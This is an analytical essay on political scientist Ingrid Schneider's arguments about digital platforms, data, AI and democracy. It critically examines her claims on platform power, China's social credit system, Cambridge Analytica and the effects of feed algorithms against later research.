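# Ingrid Schneider on artificial intelligence, big data and the future of democracy

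## Schneider's work and her standard for judging digital technology

Ingrid Schneider is a political scientist in the Department of Informatics at the University of Hamburg. She studies what happens to democracy when a handful of companies, and some states, control most of the data that people leave behind, and she argues that elected governments should regulate that control. She came to the subject fairly late. Her doctoral thesis, published as a book in 1995, was about the fetus as a new resource for medicine. She sat on the German parliament's study commission on the law and ethics of modern medicine from 2000 to 2002, and until 2016 she worked at the university's research centre for biotechnology, society and the environment. Her habilitation, the second thesis that German universities traditionally expect of future professors, was a study of the European patent system (2010). She moved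 to informatics in 2017 as a senior researcher in ethics and has been a professor there since 2022, according to the University of Hamburg's *Prof. Dr. Ingrid Schneider*.

Schneider's work on digital technology continues a concern with public governance from her work on patents, which are private rights with public consequences. A 2009 chapter of hers has the subtitle "Bringing parliaments and civil society into patent governance", and her main early chapter on data, from 2018, is titled "Bringing the state back in". The 2018 chapter appeared in *The Politics of Big Data*, a volume she edited with two colleagues. The fullest statement of her position is a 2020 article comparing how China, the United States, the European Union and Mexico govern digital platforms. Chapters from 2023 and 2024 propose data trusts, which would manage data on other people's behalf. In 2025 she published a policy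 report, *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty*, and, with Catharina Rudschies, an article on how bans on some uses of AI became part of EU law.

### Platforms, Big Data and AI

Schneider (2020), in *Democratic Governance of Digital Platforms and Artificial Intelligence?*, takes her account of platforms from the theorist Nick Srnicek. A digital platform is an infrastructure that lets two or more groups, such as customers, advertisers and service providers, deal with each other. It has network effects, meaning that it becomes more useful to each user as more people join. It often gives one service away and pays for it with revenue from another, usually advertising. Its owner sets the rules for everyone else who uses it. Schneider emphasizes this last feature, which makes platforms a matter for political science. The other features are not unique to platforms, since telephone networks also have network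 effects and advertisers have long paid for commercial television that is free to viewers.

The article gives Big Data and AI a single definition, the collection and analysis of large masses of data, mostly for correlations, patterns and predictions. Treating the two as one was common at the time. Lena Ulbricht, a political scientist who has written with Schneider, observes in her chapter of Hofmann, Kersting and colleagues' *Politik in der digitalen Gesellschaft* (2019) that nobody had clearly distinguished "Big Data", "algorithms" and "artificial intelligence". "Big Data" suggests unusually large or novel sources of data, "algorithms" suggests complex and highly automated analysis, and "artificial intelligence" suggests a system's ability to adapt to unfamiliar surroundings. Ulbricht adds that people who used any of these terms often meant machine learning.

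Still, the definition makes Schneider's subject clear. In the 2020 article, AI mostly means profiling (inferring a person's traits or risks from data), prediction and automated decisions, as when a lender scores an applicant, an insurer sets a customer's premium or a camera system recognises a face. A chatbot that drafts a letter or explains a party's tax policy also depends on patterns in masses of data, but it responds to citizens rather than sorting them, so the article's worries about sorting do not automatically apply. Her later work does cover conversational systems. She spoke at a 2023 workshop on virtual agents and chatbots in healthcare, published an article with Rudschies in 2024 on the ethics of virtual agents and virtual reality in the same field, and co-wrote a 2025 paper on virtual agents in psychological self-help exercises. This work concerns patients, not voters, and no title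 on the university's list mentions generative models.

### The belief that data are objective

Schneider's definition of Big Data includes beliefs and interests as well as techniques. She borrows the word "mythological" from a 2012 essay by danah boyd and Kate Crawford, who used it for part of the phenomenon. The myth is the widespread belief that large data sets yield a higher kind of knowledge, with an "aura of truth, objectivity and accuracy". This belief is politically dangerous because a score used to refuse someone a loan looks like a finding, whereas everyone knows that a loan officer who refuses one can be wrong.

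Schneider argues that automated decisions are not neutral, because human prejudice gets into the training data and the software, and she can point to a body of research that supports this. She also claims that people believe these decisions are neutral, but for this she offers little more than the remark that many people think so.

Pentzold and Fölsche, in *Die öffentliche Verhandlung von Big Data in politischen Kampagnen*, apply the same passage from boyd and Crawford to election coverage in Germany, Britain and the United States. They suspect that much of the public fascination with data-driven campaigning echoes the marketing of the firms that sell it, and they recall an earlier suggestion that a campaign may advertise its data methods simply to look modern. They also question how valid the voter models are. Their doubts are awkward for Schneider, who writes that the consultancy Cambridge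 Analytica "has influenced more than 100 elections in 30 countries". Anyone who takes that sentence at face value credits the firm's data with something like the power they have in the myth.

Two years earlier, writing with coauthors, Schneider had been more guarded. "Dimensionen von Big Data" is a long chapter by nine authors, including Schneider and Ulbricht, in Kolany-Raiser, Heil and colleagues' *Big Data und Gesellschaft* (2018). It starts from the premise that Big Data affects politics through shared expectations. Big Data changes what a society takes to be true, what it thinks proper and which rules it makes, and these expectations in turn shape Big Data. The three kinds of expectation and two directions of influence give the chapter its six dimensions. For example, a campaign that models the electorate may create new groups of voters and then claim to represent them, which changes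 what society believes about itself.

Schneider and Ulbricht wrote the part on fairness, which discusses the hope that data analysis can avoid human prejudice. They look for discrimination both in the entry and preparation of data and in the decision system built on that data, and report that early research had found distortions in Big Data methods too. The nine authors call their findings mixed on the larger thesis that Big Data changes the conditions under which a society makes binding decisions, and they ask for empirical tests. States can now tailor rules to small groups or areas, but their procedures for making rules had hardly changed. Political science mainly adds the caution that how deep the change goes depends on which part of politics one looks at.

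### Four elements of democracy, and a duty to protect

Schneider bases her judgement of what endangers democracy on a definition from the American political scientist Larry Diamond, who names four elements: free and fair elections through which citizens can replace the government; active participation in politics and civic life, with a lively public sphere and independent media; protection of everyone's human rights; and a rule of law in which powers are separate and the same laws apply to all. Later in the article, she surveys what has gone wrong with digitalisation but does not assign each threat to an element. The following table reconstructs her argument by matching the threats to the elements.

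| Element of democracy | Threats that Schneider describes |
|---|---|
| Free and fair elections | Campaigns exploiting the data of 87 million Facebook users; disinformation in Brazilian WhatsApp groups |
| Participation, public sphere, independent media | Fragmented debate, hate speech and declining newspapers; internet shutdowns, which 33 countries imposed in 2019 |
| Human rights | Profiling that makes insurance dearer, or a loan or job harder to get; mass surveillance |
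| Rule of law | Companies that lobby, litigate strategically and bend legal institutions towards their own interests |

The last row is the weakest because rich industries lobbied and litigated long before platforms existed, and Diamond's criterion concerns separate powers and equal laws. Schneider's chapter on China has a better example: blacklists that had stopped people from buying plane tickets 17.5 million times by the end of 2018. An entry on someone's record in one part of life shuts them out of another, and both state authorities and private platforms add to the record.

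Like Schneider, Kahl (2018), in *Big Data-Revolution, Überwachung und soziale Medien*, judges data collection against elements of democracy, but only those that concern how citizens form a political will: forming opinions autonomously, deciding for oneself where private life ends, and having public media that mediate between people and politics. Schneider lists privacy under human rights, while Kahl treats it as a condition of having one's own political opinions. Kahl's approach therefore connects surveillance to democracy more closely than Schneider's list does.

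Diamond's list alone would not apply to a company like Facebook, because in the classical view basic rights protect people against the state. Germany's Constitutional Court, for instance, ruled in 1983 that people may in principle decide for themselves who learns and uses their personal data, but that case concerned a government census. Schneider therefore adds two steps. First, basic rights also apply between private parties, at least indirectly. A company does not owe its users exactly what a government owes its citizens, but the law that governs their relationship has to respect those rights. Second, it is therefore not enough for the state to avoid violating rights itself. It also has to supervise private parties, and citizens have a positive claim to its protection against them. Schneider concludes that democracy is not only a matter between citizens and the state.

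Everything Schneider later says about regulating platforms depends on these two steps, and she acknowledges that the first holds "at least according to European understanding". That qualification matters because American constitutional rights mostly restrain government. An American lawyer could accept every fact in the article about what Facebook does with data and still deny that Facebook has infringed anyone's constitutional rights. Part of the standard Schneider uses to compare the American and European models therefore comes from the European one. She could reply that Diamond's third element already includes protecting human rights, and that this protection means little if it doesn't cover violations by companies. That reply seems reasonable, but she would have to argue for it, since Diamond's wording doesn't specify against whom these rights must be protected.

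### Where the theories of democracy part ways

Schneider says that her article is both descriptive and normative, and theory connects the two. For example, she reports that Google handles about 90 percent of internet searches in the EU. An economist may read this figure as a sign of a good product. It supports a criticism only with a further premise, such as that citizens must be able to inform themselves without depending on one company, and market data cannot establish that premise. In Hofmann and colleagues' volume, Ulbricht argues generally for drawing such premises from political theory, partly because so many proposals for governing technology come from technical debates.

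Schneider mentions liberal, pluralist and deliberative models of democracy, quotes Lincoln's "government of the people, by the people, for the people", and moves on to Diamond without choosing a model. This is defensible in a comparison of four very different political systems, since a short list that most democrats accept will be easier to apply across them than a contested model. But it leaves open what to do when the models disagree.

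In a hypothetical example that is not Schneider's, a platform never deletes a post, but its ranking algorithm decides who sees which posts, and some reach almost nobody.

A liberal starts from individual freedom and finds little to object to, because everyone may speak and no one has a right to an audience. A liberal might object that the company profiled users to build the ranking, perhaps without meaningful consent, and never told them how the ranking works. If users could see the criteria and switch the profiling off, most of the problem would go away. Some liberals would also defend the company's own freedom to arrange what it publishes.

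Pluralists see democracy as many groups and centres of power keeping each other in check. They would object even if a platform's users consented, because one firm would still decide which groups are heard. For them, the remedy is more firms, or a choice of rankings from different suppliers on the same platform.

For a deliberative democrat, even that may fail. Deliberative democrats hold that laws are legitimate when citizens have had the chance to hear and answer each other's reasons, and ten competing platforms that all rank content by what keeps people scrolling could serve this purpose no better than one. Heesen (2016), in *Big Data for a Fairer Democracy?*, points to a related confusion. The public sphere is supposed to represent all citizens and the problems that matter to them, but people also expect data analysis to give a general picture of what concerns society, and that picture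 can replace the public sphere's representation without people noticing. A ranking by clicks would be an example, because it measures attention and users may mistake the result for importance.

Diamond's list covers all three complaints. The liberal's complaint falls under human rights, and the deliberative democrat's falls under the lively public sphere, as does the pluralist's, at a stretch. But the list cannot settle a conflict among the remedies. A law that made platforms promote varied or important content would please many deliberative democrats and alarm many liberals, who would ask which official decides what is important. A government can use Schneider's standard to recognize that something is wrong with the invented platform, but the standard is less helpful for deciding what to do about it.

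Rostalski and Thiel (2021), in *Künstliche Intelligenz als Herausforderung für demokratische Partizipation*, would say that the discussion has started in the wrong place. They complain that Europeans far too often equate democracy with state regulation of technology under the name of digital sovereignty, the ability to decide for oneself in digital matters. They understand democracy as a way of life in which citizens state their positions, argue, and change their minds, and institutions turn always provisional majorities into policy. So they ask what people need to be able to do, and their answers include using technology in ways its makers did not plan, as users did with hashtags, and noticing when a system is steering them. On the invented platform, the trouble would be that people would take the ranking for the natural order of things, so nobody could form an opinion about it.

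The complaint fits Schneider only in part. Participation is on her list, and she notes the calls for better digital literacy. Nor do Rostalski and Thiel reject regulation. They argue that companies and governments hide how AI works for economic or political reasons, not technical ones, and that the law should address this. The main difference is in how they think harm comes about. In the threats Schneider describes, a company or a state abuses its control of data. Rostalski and Thiel also fear a harm that requires no such abuse, in which people hand over one small decision after another to helpful software, stop seeing themselves as in charge of their own lives, and lose interest in common affairs as well. This could still happen if a government enforced every right on Schneider's list. It is unclear whether it does happen. Rostalski and Thiel base their argument on the philosophy of freedom,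 not on data about how citizens behave, and in 2021 they themselves described AI's influence on social practices as still largely potential.

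## How control of data gives companies and states power

The abuses Schneider fears are possible only when a company or state holds a great deal of data and users can't easily go elsewhere. She explains how that situation arose mostly in economic terms.

### How a platform becomes hard to leave

The process starts with network effects. Schneider points out that most people use WhatsApp rather than Signal or Threema because they can reach most other people there. Each of a service's n users can pair with n − 1 others, but this counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Doubling the number of users from 1,000 to 2,000 therefore raises the number of possible pairs about fourfold, from 499,500 to 1,999,000.

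The number of pairs does not measure a messenger's value, though, because most users will never write to each other. Somebody whose family and colleagues all use the smaller service has little reason to join the larger one. People can also install both, which further weakens the network effect.

Users also produce data through their searches and clicks, which help the company improve the service and aim its advertising. This brings in more users and therefore more data. Schneider notes that data differ from oil, to which they are often compared, because many people can use the same data without using them up. A competitor could learn from Google's search records and Google would still have them, though it could lose its lead. In practice, the company that collects the data decides who may use them. The value of this advantage depends on how quickly additional data become less useful, which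 Schneider does not estimate. A search engine gains almost nothing from the millionth record of someone looking up tomorrow's weather, but it may improve a lot with ten records of a rare query.

Most of these services are free to users because advertising pays for them, so a newcomer can't easily win customers by charging less, as it might in other industries.

Switching platforms gets harder as a platform adds services. Someone who keeps mail, photos and contacts with one company has to move all of them to leave. Schneider concludes that people who avoid certain platforms shut themselves out of important parts of social and economic life. This is convincing for messaging apps but less so for search, where trying another engine takes seconds. Google's lead in search must rest more on its data, its quality and its place on people's phones.

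### Four sources of platform power

Schneider names four sources of power for the large American platforms and gives figures for each.

| Source of power | Schneider's figures, 2019 to early 2020 |
|---|---|
| Market value | Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple and Microsoft above $1 trillion each; with Facebook, $5.6 trillion together, almost a fifth of the S&P 500 index of US shares |
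| Number of users | Facebook 2.9 billion a month; WhatsApp 1.6 billion; Instagram over 1 billion |
| Control of search and phone systems | Google with 90% of searches in the EU and 76% in the US; Google's Android and Apple's iOS together on almost 99% of smartphones |
| Purchase of smaller firms | Facebook: WhatsApp, Instagram; Google: YouTube, DoubleClick, Motorola; Microsoft: LinkedIn, Skype, Nokia's phone business |

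These market values and user numbers have grown considerably since then. Apple and Microsoft each passed $4 trillion in October 2025, and that year Meta, Facebook's parent company, counted about three billion monthly users each for WhatsApp and Instagram. In *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty*, Schneider (2025) attributes 90 percent of the market value of the largest platforms to the United States and China, the same share as in her 2020 article.

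A high share price gives a company power because it can use its shares to buy other companies. Facebook paid for most of WhatsApp with its own shares, and that purchase helps explain why three of the largest social networks have one owner. Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn, however, and Schneider left open whether those of early 2020 were a bubble. She also thought that the pandemic would probably cut advertising revenue.

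Other purchases brought their buyers little. Google sold Motorola's phone business in 2014, and Microsoft wrote off Nokia's a year later. Nokia also illustrates the main objection to Schneider's account, that new technology can unseat large firms. It had been the world's largest maker of mobile phones until the rise of smartphones.

### DeepSeek and the open-weight models

Schneider gave a newer example in 2025, weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot. The chatbot became the most-downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, lost nearly $600 billion in market value. She wrote that DeepSeek's model rivalled American ones at a fraction of the cost and energy, and that it challenged the dominance of the large US firms. Investors soon recovered from the shock, and in October 2025 Nvidia became the first company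 worth $5 trillion.

The technical challenge has lasted longer. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far such models trail closed ones. He counted the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score on a common index to the day the open model's weights became public. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. By December 3 its lag had grown to 93 days, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

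Other measurements give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* estimates the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. By any of these estimates, a lead in AI models lasts less than a year, which fits poorly with a theory in which early leaders keep moving further ahead.

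Staying near the front has become extremely expensive, however. Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of sales at its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. Few newcomers could sign such contracts, yet Anthropic is itself a newcomer. It was founded after Schneider's 2020 article, and its quarterly revenue had been $1.4 billion a year earlier. Price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which Nolan suggests may reflect cheaper competitors.

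Moonshot ran into the same shortage of computing power. It stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled an earlier model, Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Publishing a model's weights lets other organisations run it, but they must own or rent the machines to do so. Amazon already had almost 40 percent of the world market for cloud infrastructure in Schneider's 2020 figures, so it can earn money by renting out machines to run an open model, whoever trained it.

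A good AI model does not replace a platform. DeepSeek, for example, reached American iPhones through Apple's app store. Network effects hardly protect AI developers, because people can switch chatbots without losing contact with friends, but they still protect WhatsApp. The rivals that grew to a comparable size outside American control had a government's help. WeChat, the messenger of the Chinese company Tencent, had more than a billion users by 2020, and Schneider's 2025 report partly attributes the success of China's platforms to the Great Firewall, which restricts access to foreign sites.

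The objection therefore counts strongly against expecting today's best AI developer to stay on top, but only weakly against Schneider's claims about phones and messengers. Her point about data may also come to apply to AI developers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) raises the possibility that closed developers will pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A company with more users would then get a better model, as happens with search engines.

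### What companies do with profiles

Advertising gives a platform a reason to learn as much as it can about each user. Schneider writes that platforms use profiles of people's preferences, inclinations and weaknesses for advertising, and exchange them with data brokers, companies that trade in personal data. She names Acxiom and Oracle, though Oracle has since closed its advertising business. Data brokers offer information on people's creditworthiness and taste, but also on chronic diseases, drug use, pregnancy and abortion.

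Such data can lead to unequal treatment even if nobody intends it. Suppose a lender trains software on its past loans, and people in certain streets repaid less often. The software then gives a lower score to a reliable applicant who lives there, and the applicant sees only a refusal. If most residents belong to one ethnic minority, the lender puts that minority at a disadvantage without recording anyone's ethnicity. Software that sorts job applications can go wrong in the same way when it learns from an employer's past choices.

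In insurance, even a correct prediction can do harm. For example, 100 customers might each risk losing 10,000 euros in a year, half with a 5 percent chance and half with a 15 percent chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge everyone 1,000 euros, before costs. With accurate profiles, it can charge the low-risk half 500 euros each and the high-risk half 1,500. Schneider objects that this pricing turns a shared risk into an individual one and may undermine the insurance principle.

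The customers who now pay 500 euros may find the new price fairer. That view is reasonable for car insurance, because a reckless driver can slow down, but people can't choose whether they inherit an illness. Schneider mentions car, health and life insurance together without making this distinction. Her appeal to solidarity is most persuasive for health, where she also asks for equal access to care.

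Schneider writes only that vulnerable people "might have to pay more". Her evidence shows that companies trade in sensitive data and that profiling can discriminate. She gives no figures for how many people lenders, insurers or employers have treated worse because of a profile, so the size of the harm remains unclear.

### When states use the data

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists secret documents about its surveillance. Schneider concludes from them that the agency intercepted data collected by the large platforms and used it for economic espionage and diplomacy as well as against terrorism. When a few companies have already collected data on millions of people, a state agency can turn to them for it, which gives the government less reason to restrain those companies. Rolf and Schindler (2025) argue more broadly in *State Platform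 Capitalism* that interventionist states and private platforms increasingly depend on each other, as the US and Chinese governments draw on their companies' reach abroad.

In China, the state carries out more of the surveillance itself. Schneider's 2020 article describes several hundred million cameras, a growing number of them with face recognition. In many cities, they let the authorities identify and publicly shame people who cross at a red light. Censors remove unwanted content, and dissenters face severe penalties. Surveillance goes furthest in Xinjiang, where the authorities keep the Uighurs, a Muslim minority, under repressive digital control. Schneider compares this system to a panopticon, a prison whose inmates behave because a guard might be watching at any moment.

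van ’t Klooster and Hosli (2025), in *Dilemmas and tradeoffs of digital governance models*, add a development from after her article. Under the slogan "one person, one file", Chinese companies and state bodies use software that sorts incoming data into a file on each individual and updates it automatically. This comes closer to Schneider's idea of Big Data as an instrument of rule than the example to which she gave most space, the social credit system.

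### China's social credit system

Schneider wrote in 2020 that China would eventually give every citizen a personal score. The score would take into account tax payments, loans, court judgments, visits to one's parents, posts on WeChat and friends with low scores. In her account, a low score puts a person on a blacklist that stops them from flying. Many people expected something similar at the time. A 2019 South China Morning Post report, *China’s social credit system shows its teeth*, also mentions a future score for each of the country's 1.4 billion people.

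No such score exists, and MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, an analysis from a German research institute on China, finds that an all-encompassing score was not part of the original plan. The authorities concentrated on digital files that record whether people and companies obey the law. Some cities tried out points for good behaviour but later ended these trials or restricted them to volunteers. Schneider names pilot schemes in Shanghai and Rongcheng, and seems to have mistaken local experiments for the national design. She could have known this, because the Yale legal scholar Jeremy Daum had already explained in China Law & Policy's *What's the T on China's Social Credit System?* (2018) that there was no "score".

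The 17.5 million refused flight bookings came from blacklists, which people are put on for particular acts. According to an analysis published by Nesta, a British innovation foundation, the blacklist system does not compute scores of any sort. One important list names people who have not complied with a court judgment and is meant to make them pay their debts. A separate rule also covers flight bans, the National Development and Reform Commission's *关于在一定期限内适当限制特定严重失信人乘坐民用航空器推动社会信用体系建设的意见* (2018). It lists offences such as spreading false terror alarms, travelling on forged papers or smoking on board, and provides for tougher penalties for serious misconduct in other fields.

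Schneider also reverses cause and effect, at least for the best-known commercial score. Nesta notes in its analysis that being on the blacklist lowers a person's score on Sesame Credit, which the finance company Ant runs. The 17.5 million figure also counts refusals, so someone refused ten times is counted ten times.

Even with this correction, China's social credit system is not harmless. Human Rights Watch's *China's Chilling 'Social Credit' Blacklist* (2017) describes a lawyer, Li Xiaolin, who could not buy a plane ticket because a court had found his apology "insincere", a restriction that required no algorithm. The 2018 rule on flight bans quotes the official aim that whoever breaks trust in one place should face restrictions everywhere, which supports Schneider's complaint that an entry in one part of life can shut people out of another. Daum's *Untrustworthy*, which also disputes the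 popular picture, stresses that China lacks free media and independent courts that could check the police.

The claim that the state merges data from banks, employers and platforms into one judgement on each person does not hold up. Creemers, a specialist in Chinese law at Leiden University, calls social credit "fairly low-tech". A blacklist needs only a court record, an identity number and a ticket office that checks the list, so it is weak evidence of the power of Big Data. Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, considers the citizen score a bogeyman and thinks people should worry about other, more invasive surveillance. Schneider's passages on cameras and Xinjiang describe that kind of surveillance, and they do not depend on the score.

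### How Schneider's picture of China changed

In 2020 Schneider described close collaboration between the Chinese state and the country's platforms, but her 2025 report describes a tenser relationship. The government acted against Ant in 2020, imposed a large antitrust fine on the retailer Alibaba in 2021, and blocked a merger that Tencent backed. It also passed data-privacy laws that resemble some European policies. Schneider explains that the government wants technology to help the economy grow but does not want private companies strong enough to challenge its authority.

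Van ’t Klooster and Hosli give the example of DiDi, a ride-hailing company. Regulators removed its app from Chinese app stores shortly after it listed its shares in New York, and accused it of misusing data. The company had an operating loss of $6.3 billion in the first nine months of 2021. Van ’t Klooster and Hosli see a political motive, since the authorities largely spared companies with close ties to the government, such as Huawei. Their view that the pressure was making China less competitive in AI has become hard to defend since the success of Moonshot's models.

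The newer account of China is more accurate, but it complicates Schneider's case for regulation. China's government has passed privacy laws, imposed antitrust fines and blocked a merger, which are measures of the kind she wants a democratic state to use to protect citizens against companies. It has also kept collecting data about its citizens on a vast scale. Its laws may well protect customers from Alibaba, but they protect people much less from the police, because no independent court can enforce them against the government.

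## How algorithms and AI shape political opinion

The companies that profile people for advertisers also decide much of what those people read and watch, which Schneider argues harms public debate. Advertisers pay to reach an audience, so a platform earns more when people spend more time on it. Its ranking algorithm determines which posts, search results and videos they see first. Meanwhile, quality newspapers decline, and the public sphere splits into groups that no longer share the same news. Lies and conspiracy theories spread, especially around elections and crises such as the Covid-19 pandemic. Campaigns can also use personal data to choose whom to target.

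Schneider grants that social media also help people organise protests, build networks and find alternative sources of information. Many people first welcomed them as a wider public sphere in which everyone could speak and be heard. She shows how the mood changed with two covers of MIT Technology Review. In 2013 the magazine announced that Big Data would save politics, and five years later it asked how to save democracy from technology.

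Schneider claims that algorithms change what people see, what they believe and how they vote. Each claim needs its own evidence. The first is close to obvious, since any ranking has to put something at the top, but the other two don't follow from it. She sometimes goes straight to the third, as when she writes that disinformation in WhatsApp groups contributed to Jair Bolsonaro's election as president of Brazil. WhatsApp is also an odd example for her argument, because its groups show messages in the order they arrive and it carried no advertising at the time. People spread the disinformation by forwarding it, not through a ranking algorithm.

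### What the experts expected

Her broadest evidence from 2020 is *Many Tech Experts Say Digital Disruption Will Hurt Democracy*, a canvass that Pew Research Center conducted with Elon University in July and August 2019. Of the 979 people who answered, 49 percent expected the use of technology to mostly weaken core aspects of democracy by 2030, 33 percent expected it to mostly strengthen them, and 18 percent expected no significant change.

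These percentages are weak evidence of what experts in general think. Pew Research Center invited more than 10,000 people, and fewer than one in ten answered. Those invited could also pass the link on to others. The invitations went to "experts and members of the interested public", including activists, entrepreneurs and futurists. Of the 640 who gave details about themselves, three quarters lived in North America. Schneider leaves out Pew's warning that the results represent only the people who replied. The question was also about how citizens, civil society groups and governments use technology, and did not mention companies.

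The written answers are more useful than the percentages because they include reasons. danah boyd, whose essay on big data Schneider quotes, replied that technology reconfigures power, at least for a time, and that this can benefit both social movements and people who mean harm. Paul Saffo, a forecaster, compared social media to print in the early 1500s, which also caused chaos before societies learned to live with it. Both views are plausible, but neither measures how social media had affected people's opinions.

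### What Cambridge Analytica did

The best-known case in Schneider's article is Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that used Facebook data for political campaigns. She writes that Facebook gave at least 60 makers of phones and other devices access to the data of 87 million users, and that campaigners used these data in the 2016 American election and the Brexit vote.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, traced the 87 million to a different source in its final account to Parliament after a three-year investigation (ICO, 2020). Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge, had built a personality quiz app that about 300,000 Facebook users took. The app also collected data about their friends, so Facebook estimated that it had gathered data on up to 87 million people. Kogan's company sold data to SCL, Cambridge Analytica's parent company, that eventually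 covered about 30 million American voters. Schneider seems to have conflated this affair with Facebook's separate agreements with device makers.

The regulator also contradicts her on Brexit. The data Kogan passed to SCL concerned Americans, so it could not have played a part in the referendum. Cambridge Analytica itself did a little work on the membership data of UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave the EU, but did not continue it. AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm with close ties to SCL, placed Facebook advertisements for the Vote Leave campaign, but it used data from that campaign and Facebook's ordinary tools. The letter appeared a few months after Schneider finished her article, though the commissioner said she had already held this view on Brexit.

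The ICO suspected that campaigners had used Kogan's data in the 2016 US election but could not establish which data they had used, or where. SCL mostly relied on free, widely available software. Its models predicted the traits of people in the training data with some success but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of its staff doubted the models. The company apparently exaggerated when it advertised 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million Americans.

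Schneider's statement that the firm "influenced" more than 100 elections probably has a similar origin. One of the sources she lists is a map of countries where SCL claimed to have worked, but a consultancy can work on an election without changing the result.

The affair still matters for privacy because millions of people lost control of their data when a friend took a quiz. Facebook paid a fine of £500,000. Cobbe (2020), in *Behind Cambridge Analytica lay a bigger threat to our democracy*, argues that the consultancy had become a distraction from Facebook's own business model and power. Schneider could accept this point and keep most of her argument, which is more about platforms than consultancies.

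### Why sceptics doubt the effect on votes

Andreas Jungherr, a political scientist at the University of Bamberg, has long doubted the more alarming accounts of digital campaigning. In *Disinformation and the Structural Transformations of the Public Arena* (2021), he and Ralph Schroeder called the fear of digital disinformation a "moral panic" because research had found that disinformation reaches a limited part of the public.

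A false story can reach many people but change few votes. In a hypothetical election, a million voters see such a story, and 700,000 of them already support the candidate it helps. If one in ten of the other 300,000 believes it, and one in twenty of those believers switches sides, the story wins 1,500 votes. Opponents also campaign, and their messages may win some of those votes back.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2023), Jungherr adds that software has little to learn from when it predicts votes, because people vote rarely and circumstances change between elections. A shop, by contrast, can learn from thousands of purchases a day. Because ballots are secret, a campaign also can't check its predictions against how individuals voted. This fits what the British regulator found in SCL's files.

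Indiscriminate warnings about disinformation can themselves do harm. In an American experiment that Jungherr published with Adrian Rauchfleisch in 2024, such warnings made people less satisfied with democracy and more willing to accept heavy restrictions on online speech.

The weak point in the sceptical case is that small effects on votes are very hard to detect. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need about 157,000 voters in each of two groups to detect a shift of half a percentage point in an evenly split electorate. Hardly anyone can run a study that large, yet half a point can decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. The lack of proof that platforms swing elections is therefore a good reason not to claim that they do, but it doesn't rule out the possibility.

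Jungherr and Schroeder still want researchers to examine how digital media have changed the flow of information and who controls access to the public. This is quite close to Schneider's concern with the power of platforms.

### Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X

Experiments can at least test the first two claims. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta on *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, a study conducted during the 2020 American election. Two later teams studied X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compares X's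 algorithm with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts a user follows.

| Experiment | Sample and treatment | Change in what people saw | Change in attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | 23,391 Facebook and 21,373 Instagram users; three months with a chronological or an algorithmic feed | With the chronological feed, more political content and more from untrustworthy sources; on Facebook, less uncivil language | No significant change in polarization or political knowledge |
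| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users; seven days with hostile posts moved down or up, or left alone | 91% less exposure to hostile posts, or 23% more | Feelings toward the other party 2.1 degrees warmer, or 2.5 colder, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users; about seven weeks with a chronological or an algorithmic feed | With the algorithm, more conservative content and less from traditional media | Switching it on: opinions 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; switching it off: no comparable effect |

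The Meta experiment complicates Schneider's argument because users saw more from untrustworthy sources once the algorithm was removed. Research also does not support the strong version of the filter bubble claim, that people receive only what confirms their beliefs. Schneider reports this claim without fully endorsing it. In another study with Meta, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found that about half of what the typical American Facebook user saw came from like-minded sources. Reducing this material by about a third for some of the 23,377 participants made no measurable difference to their political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues add that earlier studies of Google's search engine and YouTube found little evidence of filter bubbles.

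Their own experiment suggests why switching an algorithm off may change so little. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25 percent of those who switched to the algorithm came to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, against 20 percent of those who stayed. Those who switched also became less favourable to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and gave more weight to issues such as immigration and crime. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following these activists after the algorithm was switched off. Someone who leaves the algorithmic feed after years may therefore still be influenced by much of what it promoted.

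Another possible explanation is that the quarter of participants who had avoided X's default feed were easier to influence or less used to its content. The effects of switching the algorithm on come from this group of about 1,200 people. The researchers randomly assigned the feeds during the experiment, but participants had chosen their earlier settings themselves.

An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the range of opinion to just past 54 percent of people. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that such effects are small by convention but appeared after only seven weeks, whereas many people have used algorithmic feeds for years. Nobody knows whether the effect keeps growing or levels off. There was no detectable change in party loyalty or hostility toward the other party. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that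 opinions on current issues change faster than political identities.

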